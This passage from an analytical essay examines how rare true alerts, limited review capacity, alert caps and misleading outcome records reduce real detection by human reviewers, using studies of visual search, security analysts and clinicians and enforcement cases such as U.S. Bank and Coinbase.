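Rarity affects that judgement too. Psychologists have studied this mainly through visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reported that people perform much worse when targets are rare. The observers in that study searched pictures somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. According to *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007), those observers missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

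Fleck and Mitroff ran a similar experiment to test whether people really fail to see rare targets. Twenty young adults looked for tools among pictures of toys, birds, clothing and fruit. Half could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Pictures containing a tool | Missed by people without the key | Missed by people with the key, before corrections | Missed by people with the key, after corrections |
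|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

Once people could correct themselves, rarity no longer had a significant effect on misses. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often noticed the tool but had already answered "absent" out of habit. But in later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, people missed more of the rare targets even when they could correct their answers. Hasty key presses are also unlikely to explain why radiologists miss tumours. Fleck and Mitroff pointed out that their participants answered in less than three seconds on average, while radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan.

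Radiologists seem to miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a separate session, where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers in normal work and 12% in the separate session, according to HealthManagement.org's *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. The radiologists probably knew that the separate session was a study and may have taken more care, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rarer lesions, even among novices, but suggests that its task may have been too easy to produce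 one.

People are also more likely to miss a kind of target when that kind is rare. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by players of an airport-security game looking for 78 kinds of illegal item. The players found only 27% of the items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, but 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Analysts using a security monitor that covers many kinds of attack could therefore fail to recognise a kind they seldom see, even if the monitor's overall precision is reasonable.

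### How a reviewer's criterion depends on precision

A reviewer who misses more real alerts may have become worse at telling them from false ones, or may have started to demand stronger evidence. Signal detection theory measures these two changes separately. It assumes that each alert gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious the case is, and represents that impression as a number. For false alerts, the numbers have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For real alerts, they have the same standard deviation but a higher average. The distance between the two averages is the reviewer's separability, written d′ ("d prime"). The reviewer judges an alert real when the impression exceeds a personal threshold, called the criterion.

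When targets are rare, people mainly become less willing to report one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, each comparing rare targets with targets present about half the time. People's criterion for reporting a target was much higher when targets were rare, with an average standardised difference of 1.8, while d′, a measure of their ability to tell targets from other objects, showed no reliable change. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts in the criterion, so selective publication may have inflated the average.

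The theory also gives the criterion that a reviewer should use. An impression x is e^(d′x − d′²/2) times as likely to come from a real alert as from a false one. Multiplying this by the number of true alerts per false alert gives the odds that the alert is real. Escalating is worthwhile when those odds exceed the cost of a needless escalation divided by the cost of a miss. Solving for x gives the best criterion, where "ln" is the natural logarithm:

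**criterion = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln(false alerts per true alert × cost of a needless escalation / cost of a miss)**

A skilled reviewer with a d′ of 2 finds a random real alert more suspicious than a random false one 92% of the time. The figures in this paragraph assume that both kinds of error are equally bad. At 50% precision, there is one false alert for each true one, so the logarithm is 0 and the criterion is 1, halfway between the two averages. The reviewer then recognises 84% of real alerts. At the running example's 7.4% precision, there are about 12.5 false alerts for each true one. The criterion rises to 2.26, which is above the average for real alerts, and the reviewer recognises only 40% of them. At 2.9% precision, the criterion is 2.75 and the reviewer recognises 23%.

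This reviewer dismisses most real alerts because doing so minimises total errors, not because of fatigue or carelessness. At 7.4% precision, a reviewer with a criterion of 1 would make about 171 errors a month, missing about 13 real alerts and escalating about 158 false ones. A criterion of 2.26 would reduce the total to about 60, with 48 misses and 12 needless escalations. Even dismissing every alert unread would produce only 80 errors. If the organisation then uses reviewers' dismissals to train the monitor, the monitor will learn to treat the missed cases as harmless.

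Lowering the monitor's threshold can therefore reduce the number of real cases that people catch. In the running example, the reviewer recognises about 32 of the 80 true alerts at the original threshold, but only about 20 of the 90 at the lower one. This happens because the reviewer applies the same standard to every alert. A reviewer who could see which alerts the lower threshold added, and judged those more strictly, would still catch the original 32, but almost none of the ten added true alerts.

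In many settings, a miss does more harm than a needless escalation. A missed case of sepsis, for example, is far worse than an unnecessary examination. The next table shows how this difference changes the result. Each cell gives the share of real alerts that the reviewer recognises, followed in brackets by the share of false alerts that the reviewer escalates.

| Precision of alerts | Equal costs | A miss costs 10 times as much | A miss costs 100 times as much |
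|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% (16%) | 98% (56%) | Over 99% (90%) |
| 7.4% | 40% (1%) | 81% (13%) | 98% (52%) |
| 2.9% | 23% (0.3%) | 65% (5%) | 94% (33%) |

If reviewers treat a miss as ten times as bad as a needless escalation, lowering the monitor's threshold still reduces the number of recognised cases, from 65 to 59. If they treat it as 100 times as bad, the number rises from 78 to 85. Lowering the threshold increases the number only when this ratio is above about 27. Reviewers who weigh misses this heavily create a lot of work for others. At a ratio of 100 and a precision of 7.4%, the reviewer escalates more than 500 false alerts a month. Reviewers who spend their own time on each escalation may also weigh misses against needless escalations differently from their employer.

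The calculation assumes that reviewers know the monitor's precision and adjust to it fully. Real reviewers have to learn it from experience, and Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted more when people learned after every judgement whether they had been right. They also describe experiments without feedback in which people did the opposite, stretching a category to include more borderline items as it became rarer. Many reviewers learn the outcome of a case late or never, so laboratory studies with constant feedback may exaggerate how many real alerts they would dismiss.

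### An experiment with security alerts

Layman and Roden tested the effect of false alerts on a task closer to security work. They recruited 52 people, mostly students at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, and excluded one who failed an attention check. Participants played a junior analyst and used a written playbook to decide whether to escalate alerts about "impossible travel". A typical alert showed one account logging in from Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart. Some alerts had an innocent cause, such as a virtual private network, which can make a user appear to be in another city.

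Each participant judged 50 alerts. One group saw 25 true and 25 false alerts, while the other saw 7 true and 43 false (86% false). Nobody told the participants what share of alerts would be false or whether their answers were right. The table gives medians, with means in brackets.

| Measure | 50% of alerts false | 86% of alerts false |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts that participants escalated | 83% (78%) | 86% (69%) |
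| Escalations that were right | 80% (80%) | 33% (42%) |
| All alerts that participants judged correctly | 74% (75%) | 76% (76%) |
| Minutes taken | 13.4 (14.0) | 18.8 (19.3) |

The precision of escalations fell from 80% to 33%, a statistically significant drop. Layman and Roden took it to mean that a monitor with fewer false alarms would make analysts more accurate. But most of the drop follows from the second group having a smaller share of true alerts. The first group saw equal numbers of true and false alerts, so a precision of 80% means that participants were about four times as likely to escalate a true alert as a false one. At the same ratio, the second group's seven true alerts and 43 false ones would have produced 28 correct escalations for every 43 wrong ones, a precision of 39%. A similar estimate from the first group's average sensitivity and share of correct answers gives 31%.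 The observed median of 33% lies between the two estimates.

Both groups judged about three quarters of the alerts correctly, which also suggests that false alerts had little effect on their judgement. Roden and Layman (2020), in *Cry Wolf*, found nearly the same figures when they scored each alert separately. On average, 75% of the first group and 76% of the second judged an alert correctly.

The experiment found no significant difference between the groups in the share of true alerts that participants escalated, and the medians and means differed in opposite directions. With only seven true alerts per person in the second group, one more miss lowers a participant's score by 14 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect a moderate effect. Layman and Roden suggest that reviewers may start missing true alerts only when these are much rarer. They cite an experiment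 by Sawyer and Hancock in which people became worse at spotting malicious emails only when 99% of the emails were harmless.

In an earlier master's thesis on the same experiment, *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, Roden (2019) counted only two of the second group's 50 alerts as true. On that count, 96% were false, and the second group escalated 98% of true alerts on average, compared with 84% in the first group. Roden concluded that a high share of false alerts might make analysts better at noticing attacks, because they learn what normal activity looks like. But Roden had designed one of the two true alerts to be obvious. The later paper counts seven true alerts, and on that count the second group's average falls below the first group's. Because the result depends on how the researchers label a handful of alerts, it can't settle whether a high share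 of false alerts helps or hurts detection.

Participants adjusted to rarity less than an error-minimising reviewer would. The first group's averages imply a d′ of about 1.4. With that skill, and if misses and needless escalations were equally bad, the best policy would have led the second group to escalate only about a quarter of the true alerts, but they escalated 69% on average. They had no feedback to show them how rare true alerts were, and escalating was the safe choice. One participant in the second group thought that only a few alerts clearly needed escalating, but escalated many more "so that a threat would not go unnoticed". Reviewers in the worked case behave the same way when a miss is much worse than a needless escalation.

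The second group also took about 40% longer per alert (21.4 seconds instead of 15.6). Earlier experiments with unreliable alarms found a similar delay, which researchers attribute to people checking the alarms instead of trusting them. However, some of the extra time may reflect who was in the group. The paper describes random assignment, but according to Roden's thesis, all 20 students from one class went into the first group by mistake. Most of the volunteers from outside the classes then joined the second group, and such volunteers took 23.6 minutes on average.

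### Overload and desensitisation among clinicians

Layman and Roden's participants worked for under an hour, which is too short to test what months of alerts do to a person. Overload would work differently from rarity, because a hurried reviewer examines each case less closely and d′ itself falls. Low precision makes such a fall much more damaging. If hurry lowered the skilled reviewer's d′ from 2 to 1, and both kinds of error were weighted equally, the share of real alerts the reviewer recognised using the best possible criterion would drop from 84% to 69% at 50% precision, and from 40% to 2% at 7.4% precision.

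Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, looked for overload and desensitisation in the records of 112 primary-care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, the clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings. That rate had little room to fall, so the clearest results concern the reminders.

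Clinicians who received more reminders per patient encounter accepted a smaller share of them. For each additional reminder per encounter, the acceptance rate was 30% lower in relative terms, so a rate of 20% would become 14%. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients or encounters a clinician had in a year made no difference, so any overload seems to come from what happens within an encounter rather than from total workload.

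The 30% figure compares different clinicians, so it doesn't show that any one of them stopped paying attention. A rough calculation suggests instead that clinicians who received more reminders acted on about as many per visit as the others, and that the extra reminders had almost no effect. At the median of 3.2 reminders per visit, accepting 19% means acting on about 0.6. With one more reminder and an acceptance rate 30% lower, a clinician would still act on a little under 0.6. The extra reminders could have had so little effect because a visit has room for only so many tasks, or because they were less useful.

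Dismissing a repeated reminder is often the right thing to do. If a patient has refused a vaccine, the clinician learns nothing from seeing the reminder again at the next visit. Ancker and colleagues found that when clinicians dismissed a reminder the first time, they dismissed 88% of its repeats. The researchers could not check more than a million alerts by hand, so they treated repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts and could not say how many dismissals were mistakes. They also found that clinicians who received more drug warnings per encounter accepted reminders at a higher rate, nearly twice as high for each additional warning, which runs against a simple overload explanation. They suspected that patients who take many medicines explain this result, but they had no data to test it.

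The study found no sign of desensitisation. If clinicians were becoming desensitised, they should have accepted a new reminder often in its first months and less often later, but only one of six new reminders followed that pattern. It concerned flu vaccination for people over 65, and acceptance probably fell because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere as the season went on. However, six reminders is a small sample, and these clinicians already received thousands of others a year, so they may have become used to reminders in general before the new ones arrived.

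Other studies that Ancker and colleagues cite give mixed evidence for desensitisation and overload. In one, doctors' response rate to alerts asking them to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, which is consistent with desensitisation. A review of drug alerts found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode, which counts against overload. In another study, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after a hospital retired irrelevant alerts. This could reflect less overload, but the rate would have fallen by the same amount without any change in the pharmacists' attention if the hospital had removed half of its alerts and the pharmacists had been overriding all of those.

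Later summaries can make this evidence sound firmer than it is. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma, 2026) describes a study by Ancker and colleagues as mixed-methods research that links high alert volumes to a "progressive shift" from analytical to heuristic decisions. If this means the 2017 paper, the description is wrong, because that paper analysed records of what clinicians clicked and did not measure how they reached their decisions.

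### How researchers define and measure alert fatigue

Alruwaili and colleagues rate the evidence on alert fatigue as strong, partly because clinicians override more than 90% of drug-interaction alerts. But the override rate can't show whether clinicians reject alerts out of fatigue or because the alerts are wrong. A clinician who read every alert with full attention might have overridden just as many.

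*Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts for clinicians and found only one with explicit criteria for deciding whether alert fatigue was present. That review used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue, which assumes that more alerts cause more fatigue, though researchers still need to demonstrate this. Twelve of the reviews reported the number of alerts and ten reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. Ray and colleagues rated one review as high quality, 18 as medium and three as low.

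They also explain that the right remedy depends on why clinicians override alerts. In one study they discuss, clinicians wrongly overrode drug-interaction warnings more often than other kinds of alert, although these warnings did not have the highest override rate overall. General fatigue should lead clinicians to override every kind of alert at a similar rate, so these clinicians may instead have underestimated how serious drug interactions are. If so, clearer warnings about severity might help more than fewer warnings, and cutting the number could remove some that patients need.

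Ray and colleagues propose to measure alert fatigue as a significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses, compared with an earlier baseline and after accounting for other influences. They present this as a hypothesis for others to test. The measure would improve on override rates because it requires someone to judge whether each response was right. But if correctly dismissing a false alert counts as an appropriate response, the measure, like accuracy, can rise while reviewers miss more real alerts. For the skilled reviewer who treats both kinds of error as equally serious, the rate of appropriate responses would rise from 84% to 94% as precision fell from 50% to 7.4%, while the share of real alerts recognised fell from 84% to 40%. A hospital would need to calculate the rate for real alerts alone to see the harm. Even then, it would not know whether the clinicians were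 overloaded or had sensibly adapted to a monitor that is usually wrong.

There is even less evidence about security teams. The SANS and Anvilogic surveys record staff's opinions about false alerts but don't count the real alerts that analysts missed. People's own reports may not reflect how much extra work false alerts cause. In the Wilmington experiment, the group with more false alerts took about 40% longer, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how demanding and frustrating they rated the task afterward.

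## What happens when alerts exceed the capacity to review them

Reviewers can recognise a real case only if they open the alert, and a team with more alerts than it has time for leaves some unopened. A real case therefore has to pass three steps before anyone acts on it: the monitor flags it, a reviewer opens the alert, and the reviewer recognises it as real. End-to-end detection is the share of all real cases that pass all three:

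**end-to-end detection = sensitivity × share of real alerts reviewed × share of those recognised as real**

The second and third factors depend on the staff, and both can fall when the monitor raises more alerts.

### A team with time for 1,000 reviews a month

Suppose the organisation in the running example has enough staff for 1,000 reviews a month, and reviewers take alerts in random order. At the original threshold, the monitor raises 1,079 alerts. Reviewers open 93% of them, including about 74 of the 80 real ones. The organisation then lowers the threshold to catch more cases, and the monitor raises 3,087 alerts. Reviewers now open only 32% of them, including about 29 of the 90 real ones, so they see about 45 fewer real cases than before even though the monitor flags ten more.

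At these precision levels, a skilled reviewer who minimises total errors recognises 40% of real alerts before the change and 23% after it. The table combines those rates with the limit on reviews.

| | Original threshold | Lowered threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases in the month | 100 | 100 |
| Real cases that the monitor flags | 80 | 90 |
| Share of alerts that reviewers open | 93% | 32% |
| Real cases that reach a reviewer | 74 | 29 |
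| Share of those that the reviewer recognises | 40% | 23% |
| Real cases recognised | 30 | 7 |

End-to-end detection falls from about 30% to about 7%, even though the monitor's sensitivity rises from 80% to 90%. The shortage of staff accounts for more of this fall than the reviewers' stricter standard. If reviewers had still recognised 40% of the real alerts they opened, they would have found about 12 cases. If they had still opened 93% of alerts but recognised only 23% of the real ones, they would have found about 19.

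Reviewers can't make up for a shortage of review time by caring more about misses. Those who treat a miss as 100 times as bad as a needless escalation recognise nearly every real alert they open. With unlimited time, lowering the threshold would increase the number of cases they find from 78 to 85. With time for only 1,000 reviews, it reduces the number from 73 to about 27.

The team could instead open all 3,087 alerts by spending a third as long on each. Suppose that hurrying cuts reviewers' d′, the measure of how well they tell real alerts from false ones, from 2 to 1, and that they treat a miss as ten times as bad as a needless escalation. They would recognise about 22 real cases, compared with 19 if they reviewed 1,000 alerts carefully, but they would also escalate about 130 false alerts instead of 50. Either way, they would find far fewer than the 60 real cases they would have recognised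 before the threshold changed.

### Opening the highest scores first

Reviewers can avoid most of the loss from limited capacity by starting with the highest-scoring alerts. Every alert that the lower threshold adds scores below the original 1,079, so the team uses all 1,000 reviews on the original alerts. Reviewers then see at least 74 real cases, and closer to 80 if the lowest-scoring original alerts are the least likely to be real. That leaves between 10 and 16 of the 90 real alerts unopened, compared with 61 when the team reviews alerts in random order.

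Reviewing alerts in score order also gives reviewers no reason to demand stronger evidence, because the share of real cases among the alerts they open is at least as high as before the threshold was lowered. They still recognise about 30 real cases. Lowering the threshold then neither helps nor harms, because nobody reads the added alerts.

The benefit of adding staff also depends on the order of review. If reviewers took alerts at random, doubling the team would let them see another 29 real cases each month. If they took the highest-scoring alerts first, the second 1,000 reviews would add only five to ten, because the first 1,000 already include most of the real cases.

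These figures assume the team can sort a whole month's alerts at once. In practice, alerts arrive throughout the month and reviewers open the highest-scoring alert waiting, which works slightly less well. Rule-based security monitors may not produce the scores needed for sorting, although some organisations use a second model to rank the alerts. If a monitor gives a new kind of attack a middling score, those attacks will be at the bottom of the queue every month.

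### How a backlog grows

If staff keep unopened alerts for later, the backlog grows each month by the number of alerts raised minus the number reviewed. At the original threshold, it grows by 79 a month and reaches about 950 after a year, slightly less than a month's work. At the lowered threshold, it grows by 2,087 a month and reaches about 25,000 after a year. Clearing that would take the team more than two years even if the monitor raised no further alerts.

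Opening the oldest alerts first doesn't help. Reviewers still open 1,000 alerts a month, of which about 29 are real, but the alerts get older. If the organisation lowered the threshold on 1 January, by the end of December reviewers would be opening alerts from late April. After eight months, a bank can still report a suspicious payment, though the money has probably gone, but a patient flagged for sepsis will already have recovered or died.

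A backlog can also last long after its cause has ended. Suppose a team can review 1,000 alerts a month and the monitor usually raises 950. If the monitor raises 2,000 in one month, the team ends that month 1,000 alerts behind. Once the volume returns to 950, the team has time for only 50 extra reviews a month, so it needs 20 months to catch up.

A backlog can start when the number of customers grows, even if precision doesn't change. At the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, monthly transactions in November 2021 were 25 times their level in January 2020. By the end of 2021, the company had more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts, many of them months old, according to *Consent Order* (2023), its settlement with the New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS). Financial companies must report suspicious activity within 30 days of detecting it, but Coinbase filed some reports more than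 six months after it first knew of the activity. NYDFS found examples of possible money laundering and drug trafficking but had not established how much crime the backlog concealed.

The alert backlog at Block, the payment company that runs Cash App, grew from 18,000 in 2018 to over 169,000 by 2020, according to BankersOnline's summary of a later New York order. The regulator put this down partly to Block's failure to predict how many alerts its new customers would generate.

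Alerts can exceed review capacity even when most are accurate. According to Anthropic (2026), its models had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software by 2 November 2026, but outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them, confirming 94.2% of those as real (including some that others had already reported). Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers, some without an outside check, and knew of fixes for 629. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives a lower figure of 217, which covers only the flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger.

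### How teams shorten the queue

Organisations that can't hire enough reviewers usually open only the most severe alerts, close old ones in bulk, mute repeats or limit how many the monitor raises. Each of these methods shortens the queue but can hide real cases.

**Skimming by severity.** Reading only the alerts that the monitor labels "high" or "critical" works much like reviewing in order of score, provided that the labels separate urgent cases from the rest. They don't if nearly every alert gets a top label. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, cites an analysis of AI-found software flaws in which Anthropic's Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. The two percentages may cover different sets of flaws, because maintainers don't rate all of them. But if 91.5% of the 3,087 alerts in the running example had a top label, reviewers would still face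 about 2,800, nearly three times what they can handle. Reviewers who skim also miss real cases with low labels, and because they never open those alerts, they don't find out that the labels are wrong.

Even a correct priority label doesn't help if too few people are on duty to respond to the alert. When an attacker broke into the systems of the British outsourcing company Capita, a high-priority alert went off within ten minutes. Capita took 58 hours to respond appropriately, against a target of one hour, according to *Capita fined 14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025) by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. The ICO found that Capita's security operations centre was understaffed.

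An organisation can clear a backlog in an afternoon by bulk-closing every alert above a certain age. In the running example, about 730 of the 25,000 alerts waiting after a year at the lowered threshold are real, and the records would show all of these as closed.

Coinbase hired more than 1,000 contractors to review its backlog of alerts, but their reviews were not always reliable. In April 2022 it told its regulator, NYDFS, that the backlog was resolved. According to NYDFS, the training wasn't suited to so many people, and at first Coinbase had no system for auditing the contractors' quality control. An outside firm later sampled the work of three contractors that had together cleared about 73,000 alerts, and more than half of the sampled alerts failed the quality check. For one contractor, 96% of a sample of 186 alerts of one kind failed. Coinbase decided to review about 52,000 of the alerts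 again.

Alerts that failed the check had been reviewed badly, but many of them may still have been false. Coinbase had picked these three contractors because it already doubted their work, so their failure rate is weak evidence about the other contractors. Still, the backlog was a misleading measure of progress for several months, because the recorded share of alerts reviewed had risen to 100% without anyone knowing what share of real cases the reviewers had recognised.

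**Muting repeats.** Some monitors hold back further alerts about a patient, customer or computer that has recently set one off. This saves a lot of work when the repeats concern the same event, as they did with the security rules for Log4j. But the first review may have been wrong. If a reviewer recognises 40% of real alerts, muting removes later alerts that might have prompted a second look at the 60% the reviewer dismissed. It also hides new activity unrelated to the first alert, such as a criminal taking over an honest customer's account a month later.

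A **volume cap** sets the number of alerts in advance, usually to match what the staff can review. In the running example, capping alerts at the 1,000 with the highest scores loses no more real cases than reviewing 1,000 alerts in order of score.

Without a cap, however, managers can see that the team is falling behind, because 2,087 unopened alerts join the queue each month. With a cap, reviewers open every alert and precision looks healthy, because the real cases that the cap excludes now count as cases that the monitor never flagged. If the number of monitored cases doubled, the original threshold would flag 160 real cases a month, but the capped monitor would still raise 1,000 alerts. As many as 86 of those 160 cases could then go unflagged without any visible change in the team's workload, and managers would find out only if someone checked the excluded cases.

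### Alert caps at U.S. Bank

U.S. Bank, one of the largest banks in the United States, set its monitoring software to produce a fixed number of alerts each month from at least 2009 until July 2014. In 2018 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that enforces the reporting rules for money laundering, fined the bank $185 million. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), the software ran 22 queries on the bank's transactions, and the bank capped the six that raised the most alerts. Staff checked what the caps left out, and the bank responded by stopping the checks.

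The bank set the caps to match its number of staff. For much of that time it had 25 to 30 investigators, and it still had 30 in 2012, when it held over $340 billion in assets. One employee noted that the number of alerts they worked was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels". In 2009 the head of anti-money-laundering work warned the chief compliance officer that staff were "stretched dangerously thin", and projected that alerts would rise by 47%. The anti-money-laundering head asked again in April 2010 to discuss hiring, but the chief compliance officer chose to fit the monitoring to the existing staff.

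From 2007 the bank also ran below-threshold tests, in which investigators reviewed a sample of alerts from just under the limits. In November 2011 the staff concluded that, over the previous year, an average of 50% of the transactions reviewed in these tests had led to a suspicious activity report. In the running example, only 0.5% of the alerts just below the original threshold are real, so an organisation could reasonably decide that finding them isn't worth the effort. But at U.S. Bank, about half of any extra reviews near the limit would have produced a report. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank ended the testing in April 2012 and kept the caps for another two years.

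The bank also suppressed repeat alerts. Once a query had raised an alert on an account, the software raised no new query alerts on that account for 90 days, no matter how suspicious the later activity was or whether the first alert had led to a report. A 2013 review of only three queries found that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts, meaning ones worth pursuing.

The bank also left most of the alerts that its software did raise unreviewed. A review of wire transfers in June 2013 found that more than 57,000 customers had set off alerts (possibly with some counted twice), and that the bank had examined fewer than 100 of them for suspicious activity. Investigators opened fewer than one alert in 500, so even perfect judgement could have added little to end-to-end detection.

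The bank later reviewed old transactions, which led to 1,528 late reports covering over $318 million in suspicious activity for alert suppression alone. The true total must be higher, because the review covered only some of the periods in which the bank suppressed alerts. A consultant's sample from about 2014 also suggests that the caps were far too tight. Of 68 accounts that had fallen below the limits in 2013, 26 (38%) showed unusual activity that the consultant could not reasonably explain.

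The yield was below 50% in the bank's look-backs, which also covered high-risk customers and transfers through an outside money transmitter. They generated more than 24,000 alerts and 2,121 late reports, or about one report for every 11 alerts. The yield was probably lower because the look-backs went well beyond the cases just under the limits, but it was still higher than the 2% to 5% precision that banks commonly report. All of these figures count reports of suspicion, so they measure how much reportable activity the bank missed, not how much money laundering.

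Managers knew about the problem and tried to hide it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank's main regulator, had warned several times against basing the amount of monitoring on the number of staff. When new officials took over the programme in 2012, their predecessors told them that regulators knew about the bank's practices and had at least tacitly approved them. In 2013 employees prepared a presentation for the chief executive that listed the alert caps among the programme's weaknesses, but the chief compliance officer removed the references to the caps.

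In 2020 FinCEN also fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations. According to FinCEN, two subordinates had told him that the caps made the monitoring system inadequate. FinCEN had already taken public action against other banks for the same practice.

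## Why the recorded outcomes of alerts can mislead

The recorded outcomes of most monitors, like U.S. Bank's reports of suspicion, are an imperfect guide to how many cases were real. Organisations calculate precision and sensitivity from these records, so mistakes in them can raise or lower both figures even when the monitor has not changed.

The table applies four such mistakes to the running example, one at a time. In every row, 100 cases are real or would have become real without treatment. The monitor flags 80 of them and also raises 999 false alerts.

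| Mistake in the records | Recorded precision | Recorded sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 80% |
| A tenth of the false alerts count as real | 17% | 90% |
| Nobody checks unflagged cases | 7.4% | 100% |
| Treatment prevents 30 of the 80 flagged cases | 4.6% | 71% |
| Reviewers dismiss 48 of the 80 real alerts | 3.0% | 62% |

The 48 dismissals are those of the skilled reviewer who minimises total errors and so recognises only 40% of real alerts.

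### Correct alerts that nobody wants

Security teams sometimes call an alert false even though the monitor has detected what its rules describe. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 people at seven security operations centres for *99% False Positives*. The title comes from a lead analyst who said that 99% of the centre's alarms were false positives and that analysts still had to look at them.

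Other interviewees thought "false positive" covered two different things. A false alarm has no security-related event behind it. A "benign trigger", as one incident responder called it, matches the rule perfectly but has a legitimate cause. For example, some rules flag computers running vulnerable versions of Java. Many companies have a lot of such computers, so analysts get many accurate alerts that lead to no action. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of the 99% were benign triggers, but they relied on interviewees' accounts and didn't count alerts of each kind, so the proportion is uncertain.

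The boundary between benign triggers and false alarms is also not always clear. One customer sold a product called a drop table, and every sale set off an alert for a database attack, because "drop table" is also a database command. These alerts fit the description of a benign trigger, because the rule matched the words it was written to match, but they were also false alarms, because no security event had taken place.

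If 600 of the running example's 999 false alerts were benign triggers, 680 of the 1,079 alerts would have correctly detected what the rules describe, a precision of 63%. Only 80 alerts would have been worth acting on, so precision by that measure would still be 7.4%. The higher figure is a fairer measure of the rule writers' work, but the lower one is closer to what analysts experience. If a team started closing benign triggers as "true", its recorded precision could rise from 7.4% to 63% overnight, and the monitor would appear to have been fixed even though it hadn't changed.

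This ambiguity may explain why studies disagree about how serious a problem false positives are. In the survey, 14 of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools frequently produce them. Kokulu and colleagues had earlier found that practitioners didn't consider false positives a significant issue. Alahmadi and colleagues set out to reconcile that finding with results like the survey's.

Hospitals have trouble defining when a case of sepsis begins. Many sepsis models are trained on labels based on Sepsis-3, a standard clinical definition. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (2025) presented written cases to 153 clinicians at three medical centres and found that they would start treatment at different times from the onset times in the labels. An alert recorded as early can therefore come after the time when a doctor would have started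 treatment.

An alert can also be correct but give the doctor no new information. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes an evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model on 77,000 adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. Some of the information the model used became available only after clinicians suspected sepsis. An alert that comes after a doctor has ordered treatment is still recorded as true, so recorded precision overstates the share of alerts that help.

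### How far to follow a bank alert

A bank's precision depends heavily on which step of an investigation counts as success. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* collected figures for 2017 from 19 large US banks.

| Stage | Number | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that the banks reviewed | About 16 million | 100% |
| Suspicious activity reports | Over 640,000 | 4% |
| Reports that law enforcement followed up | About 26,000 (estimate) | 0.16% |

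One alert in 25 was right if a report counts as confirmation, but only about one in 600 if confirmation requires a follow-up inquiry. The second figure is rough because it applies the median bank's 4% follow-up rate to all the reports, and that median covers only banks that tracked inquiries.

The two figures also err in opposite directions. Follow-up inquiries miss some useful reports, since investigators can search the government's database without contacting the bank. The reports filed include some that banks submitted mainly to protect themselves. Court (2026), in *Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century*, told a US House subcommittee that banks report too much because they face penalties for accidental omissions. Court is general counsel of the Bank Policy Institute, an advocacy group backed by large banks that wants looser reporting rules, so both the testimony and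 the survey support its case. But the deputy head of Austrac, Australia's financial regulator and intelligence agency, similarly warned that banks might be submitting large volumes of reports simply to avoid penalties, according to The Decoder's *Australia's financial regulator warns banks*.

Defensive reporting makes a monitor look more precise than it is. If investigators in the running example reported all 80 real cases and a tenth of the 999 false alerts, recorded precision would be 17%. It would keep rising as investigators became more cautious, even if the monitor was getting worse.

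Newer official figures mostly don't measure precision, the share of reports that prove useful. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, up from 4.3 million in 2022. According to the review, 11.7% of criminal investigations by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, began with a bank report or similar filing. In 88.6% of the investigations the IRS opened, the main subject had at least one such filing. These percentages are shares of investigations, so they are closer to sensitivity than to precision. Even if investigators found a useful report in nearly every case, almost all reports could still go unused.

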